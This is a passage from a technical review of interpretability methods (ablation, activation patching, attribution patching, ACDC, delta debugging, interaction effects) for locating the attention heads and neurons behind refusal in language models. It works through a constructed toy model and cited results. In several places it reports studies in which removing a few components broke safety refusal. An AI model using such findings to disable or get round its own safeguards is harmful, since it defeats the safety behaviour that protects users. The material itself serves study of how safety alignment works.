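Some of the difference comes from what each percentage counts. Three heads are 0.29% of the heads in this model and have about 0.09% of its parameters, or about 0.03% each. Zhou and colleagues' figure of 0.018% for the same three heads seems to count only the weights that their ablation changed. None of these percentages is comparable with a percentage of neurons.

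A search over heads has to remove each head whole, including functions unrelated to refusal. Searching over weights makes it possible to select part of a head, but there are billions of weights, so the search has to rely on estimates and may include many weights that have no effect.

Wei and colleagues' requirement to preserve accuracy can raise or lower the share of weights selected. Excluding weights that support both refusal and accuracy may shorten the list. But if those weights had the strongest effect on refusal, the search must select many weaker ones to make up for them.

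The studies also use different criteria for when refusal is broken. Wei and colleagues counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, so nonsense could count, while Zhou and colleagues counted nonsense as a failure. Removing the few neurons that Li, Zhang and colleagues found in vision-language models had a much weaker effect than any removal in the table. A smaller set is not evidence of a better search if removing it only had to produce a smaller effect.

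### The shortest prefix of a ranking

Many searches rank the components, then remove the top one, the top two, the top three and so on until the behaviour breaks. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) similarly removes the top n heads, ranked by their contribution to a direction associated with refusal. The first set to break the behaviour is the shortest *prefix* of the ranking that does so, which is not necessarily a minimal set.

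Suppose the ranking is W, X, Y, Z, and the behaviour breaks only when X and Z are both removed. The search stops after removing all four components, although removing X and Z would have been enough.

In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, a study of general language ability, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) show how much the ranking matters. They looked for neurons whose removal stops a model from producing sensible text. They added noise to the input, ranked neurons by how much their activations changed, and removed them in that order until perplexity rose at least tenfold. This took between 3 and 45 neurons in 21 models, and 7 in Llama 3.3 70B.

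They describe these sets as minimal, but for most models they show only that no shorter prefix of the same ranking would be enough. They also ranked neurons by activation and by gradient in three models with 70 to 72 billion parameters. Removing the top 1,000 neurons in either ranking didn't cause a comparable collapse, whereas removing 3 to 7 neurons from the noise ranking did. A researcher with only the activation ranking could have concluded that language ability was spread over thousands of neurons.

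The number of neurons needed can also depend on the threshold. For Qwen2.5 32B, the tenfold rise took 45 neurons, but the top 1,000 were not enough for a hundredfold rise. For Gemma 7B, 3 neurons were enough at every threshold tested.

In two small models, each with a prefix of four neurons, Qin and colleagues tested all 15 ways of removing one or more of those neurons. In Llama 3.2 1B, the original perplexity was 17.9. It was at most 18.5 after removing any one neuron, 19.7 after any two and 24.9 after any three, but about 1.6 million after removing all four. This prefix was therefore minimal in the sense that no smaller part of it had the same effect, though another set of two or three neurons elsewhere in the model might.

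These four neurons would also be hard to find by ablating neurons one at a time, because removing any one of them alone does little damage. Adding with rescoring would have the same difficulty until it had found three of them.

Checking every subset of the 45 neurons in Qwen2.5 32B would take about 35 trillion tests, but a much shorter check can find unnecessary neurons. The researcher removes all 45, then restores them one at a time. If the model still fails with a neuron restored, that neuron can stay in place for the rest of the check. One pass takes 45 tests, and repeating it until no more neurons can be restored gives a breaking set in which every remaining member is necessary.

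## Activation patching: exchanging activations between two runs

Activation patching replaces a component's output in one run with its output from another run, usually on a different prompt. The experimenter chooses the second prompt to control which piece of information changes. Ablation instead replaces the output with zero or an average. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends patching over ablation in most situations because of this added control, and notes that patching tends to keep the model's internal values closer to those of a normal run.

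### One head and two prompts

Suppose a chat model refuses "How do I make a bomb?" and answers "How do I make a cake?". If the two prompts have the same number of tokens, each position in one matches a position in the other. To test one attention head, a researcher takes four steps:

1. Run the cake prompt and store the head's output at every position.
2. Run the bomb prompt and measure how strongly the model favours refusal.
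3. Run the bomb prompt again, overwriting the head's output with the stored values. Later components now compute their outputs from the altered residual stream.
4. Measure again. The change since step 2 is the head's patching effect.

A common measurement is the *logit difference*. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores to probabilities. Here the difference could be the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure". Suppose it is +4 on the bomb prompt and −2 on the cake prompt, and patching the head lowers it to +1 on the bomb prompt. The patch has covered 3 of the 6 points between the two runs, an effect of 50%.

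The exchange also works in the other direction. Putting the head's output from the bomb run into the cake run might raise the difference from −2 to −1, an effect of only 17%. *Noising* puts values from the other prompt into the run that shows the behaviour, here refusal, and tests whether refusal depends on what the head contributes. *Denoising* puts values from the refusing run into the one that answers, and tests whether that contribution is enough to cause refusal on a harmless prompt. The two can give opposite results, because noising one head at a time misses heads that can each cause refusal alone, while denoising one at a time misses heads that have to work together.

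Denoising a set of components can restore a behaviour even when the set is not sufficient to produce it alone. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together by raising the score of "Prize". Noising identifies both the head and the neuron, but denoising identifies only the neuron, because its stored activation already includes the effect of the head's output. Similarly, denoising a single late neuron could restore refusal even if that neuron would never fire without earlier heads that detect harm. To show that a set is sufficient, a researcher has to noise everything outside it and let its members compute their own outputs.

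### What a pair of prompts can reveal

Patching detects only components that process the difference between the two prompts. If a researcher patches activations from "The Louvre is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in", the large effects will come from components that handle the landmark. If the activations come from an Italian translation of the Colosseum prompt instead, the large effects will come from components that handle the language.

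A component with the same activation in both runs has no patching effect at all. Let a be its activation in the first run, a + δ its activation in the second, and M the measurement. The effect is

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a),

which is exactly 0 when δ is 0, whatever the measurement and however much the model needs the component. For example, a head might register that a user has asked a question and is waiting for a reply. It would do the same for bombs and cakes, so patching it alone with this pair could never reveal it, even if refusal collapsed without it. Zero ablation could, and so could a pair in which only one prompt is a question.

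This is useful for finding components specific to refusal, but the bomb and cake prompts differ in more than harmfulness. Only the cake prompt is about food, so patching a head that detects food could also have an effect. A researcher can guard against this by using many pairs on different topics. Heimersheim and Nanda advise using prompts with small differences while exploring, to narrow down what each component does, and a wide range of prompts when confirming a finished circuit.

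### Choosing the measurement

Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference more than other measurements because components add their outputs to the residual stream, and each addition changes the logit difference by a roughly fixed amount. But the same rise of 2 in a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

Yes-or-no measurements are worse for exploring. Suppose the model refuses whenever the logit difference is above 0. The difference starts at +4, and patching any one of three heads lowers it by 2. The model still refuses after any single patch, so all three heads score zero, even though patching any two might stop the refusal if their effects add up. A yes-or-no test is better for checking the final set.

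The logit difference can also be misleading, because a patch that simply damages the model tends to bring all the logits closer together. This shrinks the difference between "Sorry" and "Sure", which looks like a partial loss of refusal. Checking the two logits separately helps, because the "Sure" logit should also rise if the model is really switching to an answer.

### Patching between two models

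Logits at the first token don't show whether the rest of a reply is safe. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* avoids this by patching between two versions of a model while they write whole replies. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B on ordinary conversations, then trained a copy of each further with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a model favour the replies people prefer, in this case harmless ones.

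To rank the neurons, they gave both versions the same harmful prompts, followed by replies that the ordinary version had written. Each neuron's *change score* is the typical difference between its two activations:

change score = √(average of (activation in ordinary model − activation in safer model)²)

The average covers every token of the replies, about 40,000 tokens from 200 prompts. A high score shows only that safety training changed the neuron's activity, so the researchers then tested the top-ranked neurons by patching them throughout a reply:

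1. Run the safer model on the text so far and store the activations of the chosen neurons.
2. Run the ordinary model on the same text with those activations in place of its own.
3. Add the token it predicts to the text, and go back to step 1.

They used a separate model to score the finished replies for safety, then calculated the share of the safety gain that the patch recovered. A share of 0% means the patched model is no safer than the ordinary one, and 100% means it is as safe as the safer one. Patching about 5% of the neurons recovered more than 90% of the gain, with no loss of general ability. They patched about 20,000 neurons, which is 5.7% of the neurons in Llama 2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma.

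Patching the same number of random neurons from the same layers recovered much less, so the result doesn't come just from patching many neurons in those layers. The ranking also mattered, since the effect fell off quickly when the researchers patched 20,000 neurons from further down the list. But they chose the figure of 20,000 themselves, and the procedure doesn't remove redundant neurons. In Llama 2, only 876 neurons had a change score above 0.1.

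The NeurIPS 2025 version of *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* adds a fourth model, Qwen2.5 3B, and compares the method with a pruning method and the method of Zhao and colleagues. Results for individual benchmarks vary more than the headline figure suggests. In the models trained on ordinary conversations, recovery ranged from 68% to 101%, depending on the model and the benchmark. Neurons chosen by the other two methods typically recovered between −10% and 30%.

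This result may be compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding that switching off the neurons they identified made their models comply with most harmful requests, though the two seem to conflict. Patching between models, like copying weights between them, detects only what safety training changed, and they may have found neurons that refusal needs but that training barely altered.

The training method narrowed the search further, because it could only rescale the activations of MLP neurons and left the attention weights unchanged. Any gain in safety had to start in those neurons, so the experiment is not evidence that ordinary safety training, which can change all the weights, works mainly through MLP neurons.

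The neurons weren't specific to safety either. The researchers repeated the procedure with models trained to be helpful and got a very similar ranking. For about 15,000 neurons on both lists, they then patched the helpful model's activations into the safer one. In all three models, the replies became more helpful and less safe. The same neurons seem to serve both aims at different levels of activity, which a list of neurons doesn't show.

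*Ablation Is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* (2024) gives another reason to search beyond the most obvious neurons. Using ablation and patching, it traced only 31.8% of DPO's reduction in toxicity to the neurons that most promote toxic text. Earlier work had attributed the reduction to DPO dampening those neurons.

### Estimating all the effects at once

Patching one component at a time takes at least one run per component, which is too slow for a million neurons. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects together. The researcher runs both prompts, storing every activation, and then makes one backward pass to compute the gradient of the measurement with respect to each component's activation. The estimated effect is

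Δ ≈ gradient × δ,

where δ is again the difference between the component's activations in the two runs. (For a head, whose output is a list of numbers, the products are added up.) SNIP uses the same approximation to estimate the effect of setting a weight to zero.

Attribution patching gives a good estimate if the measurement changes at a constant rate between the two activations. Suppose instead that the measurement follows an S-shaped curve, M(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), and that patching moves a from 6 to −2. The measurement falls by 0.88, from 0.998 to 0.119. But the curve is almost flat at 6, with a gradient of 0.0025, so attribution patching predicts a fall of only 0.02 and would rank a decisive component among the irrelevant ones.

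*Integrated gradients* uses the average gradient at several points between the two activations. With four points in this example, at 5, 3, 1 and −1, the average gradient is 0.111 and the predicted fall is 0.89. But following the path of each head separately, with ten points per head, would take about 25 days on one graphics processor for a single task in a model of 8 billion parameters, according to *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026). A faster version moves all the components at once and needs only a few passes, but it does not follow the effect of a single patch.

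Zhang and Wang compared the estimates with real patching on tasks unrelated to safety. The table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing the right name | 18% | 3% |
| GPT-2, choosing a later year | 44% | 33% |
| Gemma 2 2B, recalling facts | 52% | 41% |
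| Pythia 410M, recalling facts | 69% | 64% |

Across all the models and tasks, the error of attribution patching ranged from 7% to 69%. Errors like these can change which components a search returns. One GPT-2 head ranked 7th by real patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect more than fourfold. A search that kept the top 20 heads by attribution patching would have missed it.

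Most of the error came from how the rest of the network responded to the patch, rather than from the component's own curve. Zhang and Wang therefore add a second term, ½δᵀHδ, where H describes how the gradient changes as the activation moves. This takes one more backward pass per component, and it raised the misplaced head to 12th. A correction that is large compared with the estimate also indicates that the estimate is unreliable. Correcting only the heads flagged in this way gave 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. But the correction can overshoot. In one model it raised the error from 22% to 47%, and the researchers had to split the patch into five smaller steps to bring the error down to 18%.

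*AtP* (2024) identifies two kinds of component that attribution patching tends to miss. The first is a head whose attention is saturated, which means it already gives nearly all its weight to one token. Small changes then have almost no effect, so the gradient can miss the effect of a large one. The paper's method recomputes the attention exactly and uses gradients only for what follows. The second is a component with large positive and negative effects that nearly cancel. For example, a head might raise refusal by 3 points through one route and lower it by 1.5 through another, for a net effect of 1.5 points. If the gradient overestimates the reduction as 2.9 points, the estimated net effect is only 0.1. Randomly blocking some routes during the backward pass makes such components easier to detect.

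The same paper describes a check for components that the estimates still miss. The researcher sets aside the highest-scoring components and runs actual patches on random groups of the rest. If these patches have little effect, the estimates are unlikely to have missed a component with a large effect. The check would be sensible to add to any refusal study that relies on gradients, since it takes far fewer runs than patching every component.

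### From scores to a set

Patching gives the researcher a score for each component, but choosing a set also requires a rule for which components to keep. The simplest rules keep the top k components or all those that score above a threshold. Like rank and cut, these rules ignore how components combine. Zhang and Wang's correction doesn't solve this, because it leaves out the terms for pairs of components.

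The standard rule that tests components in context is automated circuit discovery (ACDC). *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced it to automate the patching experiments that researchers had been doing by hand. A recent overview, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), still presents it as the way to automate them. ACDC searches over connections, or *edges*, rather than whole components. Every component adds to the residual stream, so each one has an edge to every component in a later layer. Patching an edge changes what one later component receives from an earlier one, while all the other later components still receive the original value.

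```
H = all edges
for each component v, from the output back to the input:
    for each edge e that leads into v:
        if D(H without e) − D(H) < τ: take e out of H
return H
```

D(H) is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the full model's next-token probabilities and those of a model in which every edge outside H carries values from the other prompt. The search removes an edge if doing so increases D(H) by less than the threshold τ.

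ACDC is a single pass of backward elimination with a different test. It compares each candidate with the set from the step before, instead of the fixed standard used in ordinary elimination, so small losses can accumulate. With τ at 0.01, a thousand removals that each add 0.009 bring the divergence to 9, which is enough to cut the probability of an almost certain next token to about 1 in 8,000. The finished circuit therefore needs a separate test of how well it reproduces the behaviour. Like the result of any single pass, it also may not be 1-minimal.

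Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on circuits that researchers had already identified. One was the circuit GPT-2 small uses to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. This is good evidence that the search can avoid irrelevant edges, but weaker evidence that nothing is missing, since the circuits found by hand may be incomplete.

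ACDC's results depended heavily on its settings. Two of the test models were tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so their correct circuits were known. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly when the removed edges carried zeros, but did poorly when they carried values from other inputs. In another case, the order in which it tried the edges changed the result. ACDC also tended to miss heads that work against the correct answer. In the name task, it recovered none of these heads when it used the logit difference, and recovered them only at very small thresholds when it used the divergence. A refusal search that measured only the strength of refusal could likewise miss components that suppress refusal.

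The 68 edges also depend on the rest of the model to work. The other edges still carry values from a similar sentence about a war and its dates, so they supply everything the two prompts have in common. A refusal circuit found with the bomb and cake prompts would likewise depend on the rest of the model for the information that someone has asked how to make something. Its size would measure how many connections carry the difference between the two requests. A search that replaced everything else with zeros could return a much larger set.

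ACDC also needs at least one test for every edge. A chat model with 1,024 heads and 32 MLP blocks has more than half a million edges, even if each head counts as having a single input. At one minute per test, the search would take about a year. It becomes practical only with a faster measurement, such as first-token probabilities, or with attribution patching to discard most of the edges first. Attribution patching can wrongly score an edge near zero, however, and the circuit then can't contain that edge.

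## The four methods on one small model with a known answer

When two searches of a trained model disagree, it is hard to tell which is wrong because nobody knows the model's true circuit. The usual remedy, described in *InterpBench* (2024), is to test the methods on models built around a known circuit. The model in this section has eight components, few enough to check all 256 possible sets. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) similarly enumerates every circuit in a small network trained to compute XOR.

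This model was built to make the methods disagree, so it shows how they can disagree but not how often they do. Other constructed models would give a different impression. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) measured how far each component's effect depended on the rest of the model in 129 small transformers compiled from programs, and found practically no such dependence in 99 of them.

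### The model

Each component outputs 1 when it is active and 0 when it isn't, and none takes input from another.

| Component | Active on | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | harmful prompts | either one produces the refusal signal, if C is also active |
| C | harmful prompts | the refusal signal needs it |
| D | every prompt | pushes towards answering |
| E | every prompt | pushes towards refusing |
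| F | harmful prompts | none |
| G | prompts about cooking | none |
| H | prompts about sport | none |

The model refuses when this score is above 0:

score = C × max(A, B) + 2E − 2D

In the full model, D and E cancel, so the score is 1 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones. Removing a component means setting its output to 0. Without E, the score is at most −1, so the model answers everything. Without D, the score is at least 2, so the model refuses everything. With both removed, the model behaves normally.

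The test is whether the model refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones. A set passes if it contains C, at least one of A and B, and either both or neither of D and E. That makes 48 sufficient sets, of which only four are 1-minimal: {A, C}, {B, C}, {A, C, D, E} and {B, C, D, E}. The first two are the smallest sets. The test isn't monotone, since {B, C} passes but {B, C, D} fails.

### Delta debugging

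The table lists ddmin's tests, leaving out repeats, with the components in order from A to H. It shows each set without commas.

| Current list | Groups | New tests | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to H | 2 | ABCD, EFGH | both fail, so split further |
| A to H | 4 | AB, CD, EF, GH, CDEFGH, ABEFGH, ABCDGH, ABCDEF | the last passes, so drop G and H |
| A to F | 3 | CDEF, ABEF | both fail, so split further |
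| A to F | 6 | A, B, C, D, E, F, BCDEF | the last passes, so drop A |
| B to F | 5 | BDEF, BCEF, BCDF, BCDE | the last passes, so drop F |
| B to E | 4 | CDE, BDE, BCE, BCD | all fail, so stop |

After 27 tests the search returns {B, C, D, E}, twice the size of the smallest set. To reach {B, C} it would have had to remove D and E together, but it always put them in different groups. They were first in separate halves and then in separate pairs, CD and EF.

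If the components are listed in the order D, E, A, B, C, F, G, H, the search puts D and E in their own group as soon as it splits the list into four. It drops that group on its seventh test, then drops G and H, then A, then F, and returns {B, C} after 16 tests.

Running ddmin again on {B, C, D, E} would also help. The new run starts with two groups, so its first test is {B, C}, which passes. But if the components were in the order B, D, C, E, both halves would fail and the second run would change nothing. Removing each pair of members in turn is more reliable and takes six tests. Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* calls a set 2-minimal if it fails whenever it loses one or two members, and {B, C, D, E} does not meet that definition.

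Skipping all subsets of failed sets rules out both smallest sets here, because both are subsets of {A, B, C, D}, which fails the first test. In the order A to H, this shortcut reduces the 27 tests to 11 and gives the same four-component result, but it would prevent the second run from testing {B, C}. Tao and Xue (2025) propose a compromise in *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment*. Their method tracks how well the results so far fit monotonicity and skips a test only with a probability based on that fit. Adding it to Chisel, an existing program reducer, cut processing time by 59.2% and made the reduced programs 6.7% smaller.

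All these runs used a test with two parts. If a researcher checked only that the model refuses harmful prompts, a search in the order A to H would still reject {A, B, C, D} but would now accept {E, F, G, H}, because E without D refuses everything. The search would then narrow this set to {E, F} and then to {E}, using four tests in total. {E} is the smallest set that passes this weaker test, so a better search algorithm would return the same useless answer. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of a similar problem with components that work against a behaviour. A circuit that leaves them out can appear to recover the full behaviour with only half of the components that support it.

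Programmers have met the same problem. When Zeller minimized random input that crashed the text formatter TROFF, one input shrank to 3 characters if any crash counted, but only to 393 if the crash had to happen at the same point in the program as the original.

### Removing components from the full model

Backward elimination in the order A to H removes A, F, G and H. A second pass removes nothing more, so the search ends at {B, C, D, E} after 12 tests. If it tries B before A, it ends at {A, C, D, E}.

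No order leads to a smallest set. When the search tries to remove either D or E, the other is still there, so the test fails and the component stays. Delta debugging could avoid this with a suitable order because it sometimes removes two components at once.

Ablating each component on its own takes eight tests. Removing C, D or E alone makes the test fail, so the method returns {C, D, E}. Each is a breaking set by itself, but together they are not a sufficient set, because they include neither A nor B. Ranking components by how much their removal lowers the refusal rate would also miss D, since the model without D still refuses every harmful prompt.

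Removing A alone has no effect because B takes its place, so A and B get the same score as F, G and H, which do nothing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports the same problem in a larger constructed example with 100 nearly dormant backups and 100 inert units. Scores from the intact model distinguished the backups from the inert units no better than chance.

The hitting-set algorithm goes on to remove pairs, so it does find A and B:

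1. Removing single components gives the breaking sets {C}, {D} and {E}.
2. Their smallest hitting set is {C, D, E}, which fails the test.
3. The algorithm removes the ten pairs that contain none of C, D and E. Only removing {A, B} makes the test fail.
4. The smallest hitting sets are now {A, C, D, E} and {B, C, D, E}. Either passes, so the algorithm returns one of them.

Backward elimination also ends with four components, although the true minimum is two. A researcher who assumed the test was monotone would take four as the proven minimum.

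The error comes from testing removals only from the full model. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* defines a blocking set as one whose removal leaves no sufficient set among the remaining components. {D} is not a blocking set, because {B, C} passes the test without it. The blocking sets are those that contain C or both A and B, and their smallest hitting sets are {A, C} and {B, C}, which is the right answer. Checking whether a removal breaks the full model identifies the same blocking sets only if the test is monotone.

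### Scoring activity

For spectrum-based localization, suppose the researcher records the full model on five refused prompts and five answered ones. Two of the answered prompts are about cooking and one is about sport. With refused prompts in the place of failing tests, the counts and Ochiai scores are:

| Components | AF | AP | NF | NP | Ochiai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, F | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5/√(5 × 5) = 1.00 |
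| D, E | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5/√(5 × 10) = 0.71 |
| G | 0 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| H | 0 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

Tarantula gives the same order, with scores of 1, 0.5 and 0. Neither formula can distinguish F from the three components that produce the signal, because all four are active on the same prompts.

The result then depends on how many of the top-ranked components the researcher keeps. The top four, {A, B, C, F}, are sufficient, though F is useless and A and B can replace each other. The top five are not sufficient, because they include D or E but not both. The top six are sufficient again. A researcher who wanted only two components would have to choose them from the four tied at the top, and only two of the six possible pairs pass the test.

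The ranking is still a good starting point for delta debugging. If ddmin starts from A, B, C and F with everything else removed, it reaches {B, C} in ten tests, including one for the shortlist. The screen has already discarded D and E together, which ddmin failed to do in the order A to H.

### Exchanging activations

Activation patching here uses the earlier pair of prompts about a bomb and a cake. A, B, C and F are 1 in the bomb run and 0 in the cake run, while D and E are 1 in both.

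Noising puts values from the cake run into the bomb run. Changing C to 0 stops the refusal. Changing only A or only B doesn't stop it, because the other still works. Patching D or E has no effect, because each is 1 in both runs. Noising one component at a time therefore finds only C.

Denoising puts values from the bomb run into the cake run. Restoring C alone has no effect because A and B are still 0, and restoring A or B alone has no effect because C is still 0, so denoising one component at a time identifies no components.

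Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, recommend combining the two directions, because one finds the inputs to an AND gate (which needs all of them) and the other finds the inputs to an OR gate (which needs only one). Their proof covers only one gate at a time, however. In this model an OR gate feeds an AND gate, so both directions miss A and B, and combining them still finds only C.

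Testing components in pairs solves the problem. Denoising each of the 28 pairs produces a refusal in exactly two cases, {A, C} and {B, C}. This is the only method here that finds both smallest sets. Noising pairs also reveals A and B, because the refusal stops when both change to 0.

The number of pairs grows quickly with the size of the model. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs, while a chat model with 1,024 heads has 523,776. Testing that many at one minute each would take about a year. Pairs may not be enough either. He, Wu and colleagues (*Same behavior, different mechanism*, 2026) exchanged activations in GPT-2 small on the task of choosing the right name to complete a sentence, and found that no single head or pair was sufficient. When they tried all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads, the smallest sufficient set had three heads.

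Replacing removed components with their values from the harmless run, instead of zeros, would also help the other methods. D and E then output 1 whether or not they are in the set, so they always cancel and the test becomes monotone. In the order A to H, ddmin now returns {B, C} after ten tests, and backward elimination also returns {B, C}. Replacing each removed component with its average over harmless prompts has the same effect. The trouble with D and E in the earlier runs therefore comes from using zeros. The disadvantage of both replacements, as with patching, is that the result never includes a component with a constant output.

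### The results side by side

In this table, "missed" means components of the refusal signal (A, B and C) that are not in the set, and "added" means members of the set that are not part of the signal. The last column shows whether the set passes the full test when all other components are set to zero.

| Method | Set named | Missed | Added | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ddmin, order A to H | {B, C, D, E} | A | D, E | yes |
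| ddmin, order D, E, A, B, C, F, G, H | {B, C} | A | nothing | yes |
| ddmin, order A to H, testing refusal only | {E} | A, B, C | E | no |
| backward elimination | {B, C, D, E} or {A, C, D, E} | A or B | D, E | yes |
| single ablation | {C, D, E} | A, B | D, E | no |
| hitting sets | {B, C, D, E} or {A, C, D, E} | A or B | D, E | yes |
| Ochiai, top four | {A, B, C, F} | nothing | F | yes |
| noising single components | {C} | A, B | nothing | no |
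| denoising single components | none | A, B, C | nothing | no |
| denoising pairs | {A, C} and {B, C} | nothing | nothing | yes, each |

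## Interaction effects: when single scores do not add up

In the eight-component model, removing A or B alone changes nothing, but removing both stops the refusals. The *interaction* of components is the difference between their joint effect and the sum of their single effects. It accounts for many disagreements between search methods, because most methods score components one at a time.

### The interaction of two components

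Let E(A) be the fall in some measurement, such as the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure", when a researcher removes A from the full model. The interaction of A and B is

I(A, B) = E(A and B) − E(A) − E(B).

Vaidyanathan and colleagues give an example from GPT-2 small, on the task of completing a date range with a later year. Removing one early MLP block lowered the logit difference by 0.374, removing another lowered it by 0.517, and removing both lowered it by 1.107. The single effects add up to 0.891, so the interaction is 0.216.

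The sign depends on how the components work together. The table gives a made-up refusal score for five cases:

| Relation | Full model | Without A | Without B | Without both | E(A) | E(B) | E(both) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| each adds its own part | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| they need each other | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | −6 |
| either is enough | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | +6 |
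| B subtracts a fixed amount | 2 | −4 | 6 | 0 | 6 | −4 | 2 | 0 |
| B cancels part of what A adds | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 2 | −4 | 2 | +4 |

Components that depend on each other have a negative interaction, because once one is removed, removing the other does no further damage. Substitutes have a positive interaction. Opponents can have no interaction or a positive one, but their single effects distinguish them from substitutes, because removing an opponent alone raises the score.

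GPT-2 small's circuit for the name task has both negative and positive interactions. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, and others use this information to steer the model away from "John". Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured 36 pairs of one detection head and one steering head, and all had negative interactions, as expected if the steering heads depend on the detection. Two other heads lower the score of the correct name, and all eight of their pairs with steering heads had positive interactions. Removing one steering head halved the amount by which one of these two heads lowered the score, from 1.25 points to 0.62.

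Some papers start from a model without A and B and measure the gain from adding them back. This uses the same four runs but reverses the sign of the interaction, so a positive value means that the components need each other.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen and colleagues describe the first three relations in the table as gates, in which several earlier components feed a later one. They built a toy version of each gate with two inputs. Each input is worth 1 when present, except that the second input to the ADDER gate is worth 1.5. If x is the sum of the inputs, the outputs are:

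| Gate | Formula | Both inputs | First only | Second only | Neither | Noising the first | Denoising the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | max(0, x − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | falls by 1 | no change |
| OR | 1 − max(0, 1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no change | rises by 1 |
| ADDER | x | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | falls by 1 | rises by 1 |

Their first corollary follows from the last two columns. Noising and denoising both find every input to an ADDER gate. Noising also finds every input to an AND gate but not every input to an OR gate, and the reverse holds for denoising.

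The algorithm determines how much of an OR gate a noising search finds. A greedy search such as ACDC removes the first input without loss but then can't remove the second, so it keeps one input, and the search order determines which. A learned mask also keeps one input, but which one depends on its starting values. Attribution patching finds neither, because it scores each input with the other still in place.

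The second corollary concerns two kinds of minimal set. A *faithful* circuit is a sufficient set because it reproduces the behaviour on its own, and a *complete* circuit is a breaking set because removing it destroys the behaviour.

- A minimal faithful set contains every edge into the AND and ADDER gates and one edge into each OR gate.
- A minimal complete set contains every edge into the OR and ADDER gates and one edge into each AND gate.

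Suppose a behaviour is the sum of one AND gate and one OR gate, each with ten inputs. The minimal faithful set has 11 input edges, all ten from the AND gate and one from the OR gate. The minimal complete set also has 11, but with one from the AND gate and all ten from the OR gate. The two sets share only two edges, so two researchers using different criteria could correctly report 11-edge circuits for refusal that are mostly different.

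The second corollary can fail when gates feed other gates. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an AND gate and an OR gate feed a final ADDER gate, with six edges in total. The corollary gives a minimal complete set of five edges, but cutting just the two edges into the final gate would destroy the behaviour.

Chen and colleagues also looked for gates in GPT-2 small. They ran each search with noising and with denoising, then labelled an edge AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and ADDER if both did. The labels are reliable only if the two circuits are about equal in size, because a circuit that is too small leaves out ADDER edges, which are then mislabelled. As a check, they removed one or two edges into the same component. Removing one OR edge had little effect, and removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one. On the name task, the edges into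 an OR gate nearly always came from heads with the same role, while those into an AND gate came from heads with different roles.

OR gates also make results less repeatable. Chen and colleagues ran each search with 30 random seeds and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits disagreed. For 1,000-edge circuits on the name task, noising alone produced about 22 more disagreements per pair than the combined method with ACDC, and about 90 more with a learned mask. The combined circuits were no better than the noising circuits at reproducing the behaviour, so a test of sufficiency alone would not have revealed the missing OR edges.

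### What a noising score contains

Real components are rarely perfect gates. Vaidyanathan and colleagues give a formula for the difference between noising and denoising that covers every case in between. For one component M, they compare four runs. M can have its value from the harmful prompt or the harmless one, and so can everything else that reaches the later layers without going through M. The earlier example of a head patched between the bomb and cake prompts gives these logit differences:

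| | M from the bomb prompt | M from the cake prompt |
|---|---|---|
| the rest from the bomb prompt | +4 | +1 |
| the rest from the cake prompt | −1 | −2 |

Noising compares the two values in the top row, so its effect is 4 − 1 = 3. Denoising compares those in the bottom row, so its effect is −1 − (−2) = 1. The difference between the effects is the interaction of M with the rest of the model:

interaction = (4 − 1) − (−1 + 2) = 4 − 1 + 1 − 2 = 2.

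By simple algebra, the noising score in any network is therefore the denoising score plus an interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the denoising score the *pure* effect, because only the information that passes through M differs from the harmless run. The noising score also includes any increase or decrease in M's effect caused by the rest of the harmful prompt's information. In an AND gate, the pure effect is zero, so the noising score equals the interaction. In an OR gate, a negative interaction cancels the pure effect, so the noising score is zero.

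The interaction is small when the later layers respond in a nearly straight line. Suppose instead that they square the sum of M's contribution and the rest's. On the harmless prompt both contributions are 0, and on the harmful one M contributes 1 and the rest 3. The four results are 16, 9, 1 and 0. Noising gives 16 − 9 = 7, denoising gives 1 − 0 = 1, and the interaction is 6. In general,

size of interaction ≤ (change in M) × (change in the rest) × (greatest curvature),

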